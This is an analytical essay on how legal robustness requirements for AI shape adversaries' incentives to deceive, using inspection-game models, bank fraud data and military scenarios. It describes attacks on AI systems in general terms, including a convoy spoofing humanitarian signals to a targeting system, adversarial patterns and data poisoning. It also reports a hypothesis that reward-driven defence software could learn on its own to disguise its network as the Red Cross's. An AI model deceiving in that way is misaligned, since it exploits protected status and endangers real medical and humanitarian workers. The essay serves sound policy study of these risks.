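# How robustness requirements on AI shape adversaries' incentives to deceive

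## The question and the concepts it needs

A robustness requirement is a rule or standard under which an AI system must keep working correctly when someone tries to fool it, and the deployer (the party using the system) is penalized if it fails. The system might screen bank payments, drive a taxi or select military targets. The rule binds the deployer, but the adversary, meaning whoever gains when the system errs, also reacts to it. The question is whether such requirements make deception more or less attractive to the adversary.

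Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe a military version of the problem in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). A surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles broadcast humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation convoy, and carry digital signatures that match a registry of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends leaving it alone. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and withholds permission to strike. Minutes later the convoy releases loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, and people on the defending side are killed or injured. The vehicles were unmanned carriers with no medics aboard, disguised so that they could get as deep as possible into contested ground before anyone fired.

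The three lawyers draw from this what they call a compliance paradox. The law of armed conflict gives medical units, civilians and surrendering soldiers a protected status that obliges the enemy to hold back. The more faithfully a military's AI systems honour that status, the more an unscrupulous opponent gains by faking it. The lawyers argue that these systems are vulnerable because they are consistent, even though, unlike soldiers, they feel no pity that an opponent could exploit. An opponent can probe a system that applies a rule the same way every time, and a trick that works once will probably work against the whole fleet.

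White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that if the law did not forbid such tricks, States would have a powerful incentive to build automated systems that downgrade or ignore protective signals, and real ambulances would lose their protection. They use this paradox as a reason to apply the existing ban on perfidy to the deception of machines, though whether the ban applies is legally disputed. The scenario is hypothetical, and the essay does not report any army that has weakened its systems in this way. A ban removes the incentive only to the extent that the adversary obeys it or expects to suffer for breaking it.

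The fake convoy gets through because the defenders have a duty not to fire on medics. A requirement that penalized the defenders for being fooled would instead encourage systems that distrust the signal, which is the outcome the essay warns against.

### How a rule reaches the adversary

A penalty on the deployer affects the adversary only indirectly. The penalty changes the deployer's costs, the deployer changes the system, and the adversary sees or guesses the change and responds. Any of these steps can fail. A deployer may find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to rebuild the system, or may rebuild it in a way no outsider notices.

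There are still reasons to take the last step seriously. Manheim (2018) points out in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that an opponent who can model a system can pick the cases it handles badly, much as a chess engine can learn to choose the openings in which its rival is weakest. The opponent's model may be crude. Kwik (2024) notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that an adversary on a battlefield often cannot find out what label the enemy's software gave to a disguised soldier, and learns only whether the soldier drew fire.

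AI may even arrive at this response without a human thinking of it. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error. If past records showed that attackers seldom touch the systems of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), software rewarded for reducing attacks could disguise its own network as the ICRC's without being told to. They argue that this is feasible but do not report a case. The disguise would work only against an opponent who respects the Red Cross, so this is another instance of the compliance paradox, though here nobody intends it.

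### Three errors

"Being fooled" covers several failures, which are easier to see in a bank's payment check than on a battlefield. Suppose software screens each payment and decides whether to release it.

- **Missed deception** is the error of accepting a false signal as genuine. A thief with stolen card details poses as the customer, and the bank pays.
- **Wrongful rejection** is the error of treating something genuine as fake. The real customer tries to buy a train ticket abroad, and the bank blocks the card.
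- **Induced harm** is harm to a third party that the adversary tricks the system into causing. A criminal gets the bank to freeze the account of someone who has done nothing wrong.

The freezing example has happened in South Korea, where banks suspend accounts that appear to have received the proceeds of telephone scams. Asia Business Daily's *Relief for Victims of New 'Account Threat' Scam* describes criminals who pose as scam victims, have a target's account frozen and then demand money to get the freeze lifted. In another form, described in Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?*, a stranger sends money to the target and the bank freezes the whole account. Suspensions of all kinds rose from 27,652 in 2023 to 32,409 in 2024, but the total is weak evidence about extortion because banks also freeze the accounts of actual fraudsters.

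The authorities have revised the rules in response. In 2023 they moved to let banks freeze only the disputed sum when the account did not appear to be used for fraud. Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports that in May 2026 the Financial Supervisory Service announced that banks would have to answer an account holder's objection within five business days. Previously they had no separate deadline. Both changes make a freeze less useful to a blackmailer by limiting the damage from a mistaken freeze, and neither depends on the bank getting better at spotting the lie.

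With the evidence held fixed, the bank can miss fewer deceptions only by blocking more payments, and some of the extra blocks will affect honest customers. A rule that fines the bank only for missed deceptions therefore pushes it to be stricter. This hurts the card thief but helps the blackmailer, whose scheme relies on a bank that imposes freezes before investigating. A rule that punishes only wrongful rejections has the opposite effect. Even at one bank, whether the requirement deters deception depends on the deceiver, because different deceivers exploit different errors.

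The same division applies to the convoy, where sparing the disguised carriers is a missed deception and firing on a real ambulance is a wrongful rejection. As an example of induced harm, Kwik imagines an adversary who goes to a village market and hands out bags printed with a pattern that makes a guard turret classify the people carrying them as targets.

### Checking, guessing and announcing

A deployer who cannot tell a real signal from a fake one at a glance can sometimes verify it, which means spending time or money on a check that shows whether it is genuine. The bank can telephone the customer before releasing the money, though this takes staff time and delays honest customers. For protected status, Kwik and Wiese point to the ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem, a marker backed by a cryptographic certificate. They consider it extremely unlikely that defensive software would forge it.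 Matching a signal against a list does not verify it if the adversary can reproduce the entry. In the convoy scenario, the targeting system consulted a registry, but the adversary had copied what the registry listed.

Because verification takes resources, the deployer will not want to use it every time, and the adversary knows that. Game theory, the formal study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has terms for this situation. A best response is the option that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player is doing. If the bank never telephones, the thief's best response is to try every time. The bank's best response is then to telephone every time, which makes the thief stop trying. The bank is now spending money on calls that catch nobody, so it stops making them and the cycle starts again.

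No pair of fixed choices is stable here, but a mixed equilibrium can be, in which each side randomizes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) give the example of a software vendor who can inspect customers for breaches of their licence. A customer gains 10 units by cheating unnoticed and loses 90 if caught, so an inspection rate of one in ten makes cheating and complying equally good. The players need not literally randomize, because the rates can also describe a population in which some fraction of thieves make an attempt and the bank checks some fraction of payments. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so in equilibrium a penalty on the bank affects how often thieves try, though finding the direction of that effect requires a calculation.

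All of this assumes that the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, instead commits to a strategy and announces it before the other moves. If the vendor can credibly announce an inspection rate even slightly above one in ten, the customer's best response is to comply, and the vendor does better than in the mixed equilibrium.

Commitment still helps the inspector when inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If both sides choose simultaneously, the inspected party sometimes violates the rules, but if the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would use in that case, the inspected party complies as long as any visits remain. The model assumes that a visit always detects a violation under way, whereas a telephone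 call to a bank customer may not.

In these models, the inspector announces a probability of checking. Turocy and von Stengel caution that announcing a fixed action can be a disadvantage, because the other side then knows exactly what to exploit. A targeting system that always holds fire on a medical signal, with no further check, in effect announces a fixed action, as does a bank known never to check payments below a certain size. A public rule could in principle provide a useful commitment, since a deployer cannot quietly abandon a checking rate that the law prescribes, but whether it helps depends on whether it fixes a rate of checking or a predictable response.

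### What the adversary is after

The thief in the bank example wants money, but other adversaries have different aims. Marcus Comiter separates three in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019): to hide something from a system, to cause damage through it, and to degrade faith in it until its operator shuts it down. The official US taxonomy, from the standards agency NIST (2025), instead distinguishes between forcing outputs that suit the attacker and disrupting the service for everyone else. Comiter's division is more useful for studying incentives because it starts from what the attacker gains.

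The card thief and whoever sends the fake convoy both aim to get past the system. In another of Kwik's examples, an army sews a pattern into its uniforms so that the enemy's software can't detect its infantry.

Adversaries who turn the system on others can have different aims. They may want the deployer's weapons to hit the deployer's own troops, they may want civilian deaths for their effect on public support, or they may not care what gets hit. Kwik's historical parallel is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably Britain wanted the bombs to miss their military targets, not to destroy English homes. The South Korean blackmailer comes closer to needing the harm, since the blackmailer is holding the frozen account to ransom.

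An adversary who wants to discredit the system can use any error, which makes the attack technically easier than one that needs a particular mistake. In Comiter's example, an attacker manipulates a video alarm into reacting to stray cats and blowing trees until the owners switch it off, and a real intruder walks in. In Kwik's market scenario, the outcry over dead villagers may force an army to retire a fleet of turrets that otherwise work well.

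These aims determine whether the adversary cares about the penalty. A card thief gains nothing when a regulator fines the bank, but an insurgent who wants the turrets gone gains from anything that makes errors worse for the army, such as a fine, a suspension or an inquiry. A heavier penalty therefore makes each successful trick more valuable to the insurgent. It also gives the army a reason to strengthen its defences, which may make success rare enough to outweigh that gain.

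### Attempts and successes

More deception can mean more attempts or more successful attempts, and the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in British payment fraud between 2024 and 2025. In 2025 banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which the customer never approves the payment. That was 70p of every £1 attempted, according to UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body. In 2024 banks stopped £1.45 billion, or 67p of every £1, according to TechRound. Dividing the amount stopped by the share stopped gives attempts of about £2.2 billion in 2024 and £2.4 billion in 2025, a rise of roughly a tenth. Yet unauthorised losses fell 5%, to £703.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026).

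Confirmed frauds of all types, meaning ones that succeeded, rose 11% to a record 4.06 million, as criminals took smaller sums from more people. Someone could use the same year's figures to argue that fraud is growing (by attempts or victims) or that defences are improving (by share stopped or unauthorised losses). Losses to scams that trick the customer into approving the payment rose 19%, to £576.4 million. We would expect this rise if criminals were moving away from the better-defended route, but the totals alone cannot establish that they were.

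A robustness requirement that improves screening lowers the chance that any one attempt works, but a criminal may respond by making more attempts if each takes little money or effort. The number of attempts may also fall while the damage rises, if only the most capable adversaries keep trying. Even when attempts fail, the bank pays for the checks and some honest customers have their payments blocked.

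## What existing rules punish

Britain requires banks to repay most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, so a bank may have to pay for a missed deception no matter how careful it was. Most other rules that bear on deceived AI systems work differently. Some penalize a weak design whether or not anyone exploits it, some make manufacturers pay for injuries, and the laws of war forbid attacks on protected people.

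### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets heavy requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications or scores people for credit. Article 15 includes two requirements that would both ordinarily be called robustness. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and they must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Only the second requirement concerns deception, and the Act treats it as cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates natural robustness, which often concerns differences between training data and the real world, from robustness against an adversary.

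The Act requires providers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to the attacks it names. These include data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 does not rank the three errors. An applicant who hides flattering text in a CV, where only the filtering software will read it, is trying to cause a missed deception. Someone who poisons the training data so that the software discards graduates of a certain college causes wrongful rejections. The provider has to consider both attacks, although it is debatable whether the applicant counts as "unauthorised", since applicants are entitled to submit CVs. If the provider then makes the software discard every CV with unusual formatting, the honest applicants it rejects are not victims of an attack, so within Article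 15 they can rely only on the general requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The penalty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, not on the employer who uses it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, except for small companies. One successful attack does not prove a breach, and a badly protected system can breach the Act before anyone attacks it. Security measures need only suit the circumstances and the risks, and the authority that sets a fine considers whether the company was negligent and what precautions it took. An adversary who wants the provider fined therefore cannot rely on a single trick.

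Article 15 does not directly govern payment checks, robotaxis or weapons. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud. Cars come under vehicle-approval law, and the Act only obliges EU regulators to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under that law. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

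Article 15 has also produced no record of enforcement, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) took effect a week earlier. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and law enforcement. The new date for systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

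Providers also lack the technical standards that would make "appropriate" more precise. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the duties the standard covers.

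The standard on attacks is still a draft. The public enquiry on CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists one standard as published, EN 18286 on quality management, and those on cybersecurity and risk management as still in development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful enquiry, with any comments left for the next edition. An objection that the draft overlooks some kind of attack might therefore have to wait until then. The draft is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. These criteria would help a provider show that it made a reasonable effort, but attackers could also read them.

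### Liability for injuries

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, starts sooner. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for injury, or for damage to their property or private data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer whose bank wrongly blocks a payment cannot claim under it.

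Suppose a vandal sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign, a robotaxi fails to recognise the sign, and the car hits a cyclist. If the car was defective, Article 13 of the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't let the manufacturer pay less on the grounds that the vandal also contributed to the accident. The directive's preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from the vandal under national law, but only if someone finds the vandal.

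The cyclist must still prove that the car was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. No car can withstand every trick, so courts will have to decide which ones a car should withstand. If the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes a defect. Article 15 of the AI Act could supply such requirements for the products it covers, but only once its duties apply.

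Taking reasonable care does not protect a manufacturer from liability. The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though EU member states may restrict this defence. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a sticker attack.

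Fines go to the state, but compensation goes to the injured person, which could tempt someone to trick a car into hitting them and then claim compensation. Article 13 lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the claimant's own fault contributed to the damage, so a claimant whose fraud is discovered can lose some or all of the money.

### The Pentagon's directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Testing must provide sufficient confidence that these weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must also design any AI in them to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing (the use of false signals).

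The directive gives some errors more weight than others. Its glossary lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a weapon that holds fire because of a fake ambulance may well have failed. But the glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Holding fire is not a use of force, so being deceived into it falls mainly under the broader demands that the weapon resist spoofing and do its job. A weapon could most easily avoid hitting the wrong target by never engaging, but the requirement to meet mission objectives rules that out.

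A weapon that falls short of the directive's requirements might not be fielded, but no one is fined. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate testing requirements.

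The fake convoy scenario shows a possible gap, because the surveillance system that misidentified the vehicles was separate from the one that controlled the weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it covers the surveillance software only if the department counts that software as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the definition would need updating to treat a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

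The 2023 text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department issued the update on time. The law requires the department to notify Congress of changes within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

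The memorandum requires military AI to be robust, but it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, without mentioning adversaries. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense asking how the department would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding or compressed testing. Less testing would give the department fewer chances to find ways to deceive a system before an enemy does.

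### The law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, places duties on both the side that deceives and the side that might be deceived. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, though it accepts some of the rules as customary law.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. The Protocol therefore allows an army to check a medical signal instead of accepting it at face value.

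The duty to verify covers only what is "feasible", so a commander who took every practicable precaution and still hit an ambulance by mistake has not broken it. For the most serious violations, which the Protocol treats as war crimes, the attacker must have acted wilfully. Britain narrowed the presumption of civilian status when it ratified the Protocol. In its view, the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. This gives British forces more room to distrust a suspicious signal.

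Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an army that falls for a fake convoy suffers the casualties, but any legal penalty falls on the deceiver. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status and betraying the trust this invites. Lawyers dispute how the ban applies when only a machine is deceived. Ruses such as camouflage and decoys remain lawful. Using the red cross emblem perfidiously is a war crime if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians to shield military targets.

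If one side violates the prohibitions in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, including the ban on using civilians as shields, the other side must still meet its duties towards civilians under Article 51(8), including the duty to take precautions. Perfidy falls under a different article, but it does not cancel the duty to verify targets either, because parties must respect the Protocol "in all circumstances". A side that hides behind civilians therefore keeps some of the military advantage of doing so, even though it has broken the law. The treaty could remove that advantage only by exposing the civilians to attack.

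### Two duties in one system

The duty not to be fooled conflicts with the duty not to harm protected people. Suppose a system estimates that a convoy has probability *q* of being fake. Let *M* be the loss to the army from sparing a fake convoy and *W* the loss from firing on a real one. Holding fire has an expected loss of *qM*, and firing has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*W*. An army that cared only about these losses would fire when *q* exceeded *W*/(*W* + *M*).

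If the penalty for firing on a real convoy (*W*) is nine times the penalty for missing a fake one (*M*), the army fires only when it is more than 90% sure that the convoy is fake. Doubling the penalty for missed deception lowers the threshold to about 82%. A convoy that the system rates 85% likely to be fake then becomes a target, and if the estimates are accurate, 15 in every 100 such convoys are real. Doubling the penalty for firing on real convoys instead raises the threshold to about 95%, which spares more ambulances but lets more disguised carriers through.

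The Protocol does not let an army set this threshold by weighing losses alone, but the calculation shows whether each penalty raises or lowers it. A designer could pass a spoofing test by making a weapon ignore every medical signal that is easy to copy. The weapon would then fire on real ambulances, and should fail the legal review that Directive 3000.09 also requires. Verification eases the conflict because a good check moves *q* closer to 0 or 1, where both duties require the same action. If there is no time for a check, the designer has to choose which error to risk.

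| Rule | Error it mainly punishes | Who pays | Is reasonable effort a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | None in particular: it punishes weak protection against attacks that cause any of the three | The provider, through a fine | Largely: measures must suit the risks |
| Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Any error that causes injury or covered damage, including induced harm | The manufacturer, to the injured person | No, but a defect that nobody could have discovered may be excused |
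| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Force against unintended targets; missed deception less directly | The weapons programme, through refusal of approval | Partly: failures need only be reduced to acceptable levels |
| Additional Protocol I, duties when attacking | Wrongful rejection and induced harm | The attacking state; individuals if they act wilfully | Yes, if the attacker took all feasible precautions |
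| Additional Protocol I, bans on perfidy and shielding | None by the deceived side: the bans punish the deceiver | The deceiving state and individuals responsible | Not applicable |
| UK bank reimbursement | Missed deception | The banks | No |

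## Inspection games: which penalty raises deception

The convoy calculation assumed a fixed probability that a signal is fake. In practice, the adversary sets that probability by choosing how often to send fakes, and a sensible adversary considers the deployer's habits when choosing. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on checking. In this game, a penalty for missed deception makes fakes rarer, while a penalty for wrongful rejection makes them more common. Both results depend on conditions that some deployers cannot meet, such as having enough staff to check as often as deterrence requires.

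### Tsebelis's argument

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed, because the police respond to what drivers do. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, by contrast, can treat the chance of rain as fixed. Tsebelis calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to analyse the driver's problem as if it were the umbrella problem.

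The fallacy matters for punishment. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) contrasts Tsebelis's view with the economist Gary Becker's model. In Becker's model, a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is fixed, a higher penalty means less crime. In Tsebelis's view, the chance depends on how the police respond. If a higher fine makes drivers slow down, patrols catch fewer people, so the police patrol less and speeding becomes attractive again. The new equilibrium has as much speeding as before and fewer patrols.

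This follows because, in a mixed equilibrium, each side acts at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. How often drivers speed therefore depends on the police's payoffs, and how often police patrol depends on the drivers' payoffs.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concludes that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. The deployer of an AI system is in a similar position to the police, and a robustness requirement changes what the deployer loses by making a mistake. The argument therefore casts doubt on punishing criminals but gives reason to expect that punishing deployers will change how often adversaries try to deceive them.

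### Deriving the rate of deception

Suppose a deployer receives a signal, such as a payment instruction, and can accept it or verify it first. Verification costs *c* and, for now, always gives the right answer. Accepting a fake costs *L*, which includes any penalty for missed deception. Verifying a genuine signal costs a further *w*, because it delays or blocks an honest customer. A rule against wrongful rejection raises *w* if it makes the deployer pay for those delays and blocks.

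| Deployer's cost | Signal is fake | Signal is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Check | *c* | *c* + *w* |
| Accept unchecked | *L* | 0 |

In Rauhut and Junker's game, the inspector earns a reward for each catch instead of taking a loss for each miss. The general game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses a loss, as the game here does. When *w* is zero, the two versions give the same formula.

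Let *p* be the share of signals that are fake. Checking costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and accepting costs *pL*. In a mixed equilibrium the deployer is indifferent between the two, so the costs are equal:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*w* = *pL*, which gives *p* = (*c* + *w*)/(*L* + *w*).

The adversary gains *g* if a fake gets through, loses *f* if the deployer catches it, and gets nothing by not trying. If the deployer checks with probability *v*, the adversary's average payoff from a fake is (1 − *v*)*g* − *vf*, which is zero when *v* = *g*/(*g* + *f*).

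All of this requires *L* to be larger than *c*. If a missed deception costs less than a check, the deployer never checks, and a small increase in the penalty changes nothing.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula, with *c* = 1 throughout.

| Cost of a missed deception (*L*) | Extra cost of checking a genuine signal (*w*) | Share of signals that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
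| 20 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 37% |

Doubling the penalty for a missed deception halves the share of fakes. Adding a penalty of 5 for checking a genuine signal quadruples that share, because the deployer then checks only when fakes are common. A regulator who doubles both penalties in the third row barely changes the share, because the two effects nearly cancel.

These are shares of all signals. If the number of genuine signals stays at 100, a 10% share means about 11 fakes and a 40% share means about 67.

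The formula also implies remedies other than penalties. When *w* is zero, halving the cost of a check reduces deception exactly as much as doubling *L*. In the third row, halving *c* lowers the share of fakes only from 40% to 37%, while halving *w* lowers it to 28%. In that case, making checks less noticeable to honest customers reduces deception more than making them cheaper for the bank.

A higher penalty on the deployer reduces deception by causing a temporary burst of checking. Suppose *L* rises from 10 to 20 while 10% of signals are still fake. Accepting a signal now costs 2 on average and checking it costs 1, so the deployer checks everything. Adversaries get caught and cut back until fakes make up 5% of signals, after which checking can return to its old rate of *g*/(*g* + *f*). Someone comparing the bank's checking rate before the rule with its rate several years later might find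 no difference and wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

Neither *g* nor *f* appears in the formula for *p*, which is Tsebelis's result again, but both affect how many deceptions succeed. With *g* = 5 and *f* = 6, the deployer checks 45% of signals, so if 10% are fake, about 5.5% of all signals are fakes that get through. If courts impose harsher sentences and *f* rises to 20, the deployer checks only 20% of signals. The adversary still fakes 10%, so successful fakes rise to 8% of all signals.

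That conclusion is fragile because it assumes that the deployer gains nothing from punishing the adversary. In the ticket-inspection model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the transport operator keeps the fines. The share of passengers who dodge the fare is then the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs 2 and the fine is 40, 5% of passengers travel without a ticket, and doubling the fine halves that share. A bank that could recover its losses from the thieves it caught would be in a similar position, because punishing them would also reward the bank for checking.

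The ticket model predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before being checked, and that inspectors take too little account of how passengers differ in when and how often they travel. The city checked passengers at close to the rate the model predicted, but not randomly enough.

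### Checks that make mistakes

Real verification sometimes clears a fake or flags a genuine signal. Avenhaus includes both errors in a model of arms control, where an inspector decides whether to verify that a state is keeping a treaty. Let *β* be the probability that verification misses a violation and *α* the probability that it raises a false alarm about a state that has complied. In the mixed equilibrium the probability of violation, *P*, satisfies

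1/*P* = 1 + (*D*/*E*) × (1 − *β*)/*α*,

where *D* is how much worse an undetected violation is for the inspector than a detected one, and *E* is the inspector's cost from a false alarm.

Suppose *D* is 8, *E* is 1, and verification catches 80% of violations but raises a false alarm in 10% of innocent cases. The state then violates the treaty about 1.5% of the time. Doubling *E*, the penalty for a false alarm, raises this to about 3%, while doubling *D* lowers it to about 0.8%. The two penalties therefore still have opposite effects when verification is imperfect, as long as it catches enough violations that the state can expect to do worse by cheating than by complying.

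Sometimes the deployer has no time to check a signal and must either accept or reject it. If the penalty for rejecting a genuine signal is *R*, the same reasoning gives *p* = *R*/(*L* + *R*), which is the threshold from the convoy calculation. If the army fires only when it is more than 90% sure of a fake, an adversary with enough vehicles can send disguised convoys until nine in ten are fake. Changing either of the army's penalties changes the share of fakes by the same amount as the threshold.

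This formula expresses the compliance paradox, which depends heavily on the army having no way to check a convoy. Suppose the army can verify a convoy without harming real medics, and doing so lowers its payoff by 1. With *L* = 10, the share of fakes is then 10%, however much the army would lose by firing on an ambulance.

### When the penalty is the prize

So far the adversary's gain has not depended on the deployer's penalty. An extortionist's gain can depend on it, because a company that fears the penalty may pay the extortionist to avoid it.

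In November 2023 the ransomware group BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, complained about one of its victims to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Ransomware Attacker Files SEC Complaint to Increase Pressure on Victim* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the group alleged that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the attack within four days. *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023), from the law firm Debevoise, explains the complaint as a response to a fall in the share of victims who pay. The group was trying to press victims to pay by making trouble with the regulator more likely if they refused.

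The tactic may not work. Cynthia Cole, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, expects the threat to make payment less likely, because paying after it can look like an attempt to hide the attack from regulators. The case shows an attacker trying to use a rule that binds the victim as leverage, but it is only an analogy for a robustness requirement, since the SEC rule penalizes companies for failing to disclose an attack, not for failing to stop one.

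To see how this affects the inspection game, suppose, again for illustration, that the adversary's gain is 3 plus a fifth of *L* and its loss when caught is 6. Let *c* be 1 and *w* be 0, and assume the deployer has enough staff to check only half of all signals.

- If *L* is 10, the adversary gains 5. The deployer needs to check 45% of signals, which it can do, and 10% of signals are fake.
- If *L* is 20, the adversary gains 7. The deployer would need to check 54%, which it can't do. Even at the maximum of 50%, a fake earns the adversary 0.5 on average, so deception always pays.

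Doubling the penalty would have halved the share of fakes if there were no staffing limit, but with the limit, every adversary who is able to try a fake does so. The share falls to just under 7% as *L* rises from 10 to 15, then jumps once *L* passes 15. A regulator who raised the penalty step by step would see fewer fakes until one increase made them much more common.

Below that point, the link between *L* and *g* makes no difference to how often the adversary tries. A larger prize only means the deployer must check more often. The prize becomes dangerous when the deployer cannot check often enough, which depends on *f* as well as on the size of the prize. A deployer who can check half of all signals can deter only adversaries who stand to lose at least as much as they might gain. An anonymous attacker abroad may lose almost nothing when a bank blocks an attempt. If the gain is 5 and the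 loss is 0.5, the bank must check 91% of signals, so many banks would fail to deter this attacker even if the penalty added nothing to the attacker's gain. Weak checks have the same effect as scarce ones, because a test that catches half of all fakes gives the adversary the same odds as a perfect test used half the time.

When there are too many fakes to check, a deployer may start rejecting every unchecked signal. This protects a bank from a thief, but it helps an adversary who wants the system out of use.

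Regulators could instead try to reduce what the attacker stands to gain. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites incident data showing that concessions to terrorist kidnappers lead to substantially more kidnappings, and it predicts a similar effect with ransomware. It also raises the question of whether to penalize organisations that pay. In the model, such a penalty would reduce *g* by making victims less willing to pay for silence, but it would also hurt victims who have no other way to recover their data. Regulators could also fine a weak design whether or not anyone attacks it, as the EU's AI Act does. An attacker then has less influence over whether the deployer is fined, though an attack might still bring the weakness to the regulator's attention.

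### Announcing the rate of checking

The deployer can do better if it can commit to a rate of checking before the adversary moves. Take *g* = 5 and *f* = 6 again, with *L* = 10 and no extra cost for checking genuine signals. If the deployer credibly announces that it will check 46% of signals, the adversary can expect to lose by deceiving. The share of fakes falls from 10% to zero, and the deployer's average cost falls from 1 to 0.46 per signal. Raising *L* can't reduce deception any further, so *L* matters only because it gives the deployer a reason to make the announcement and keep to it.

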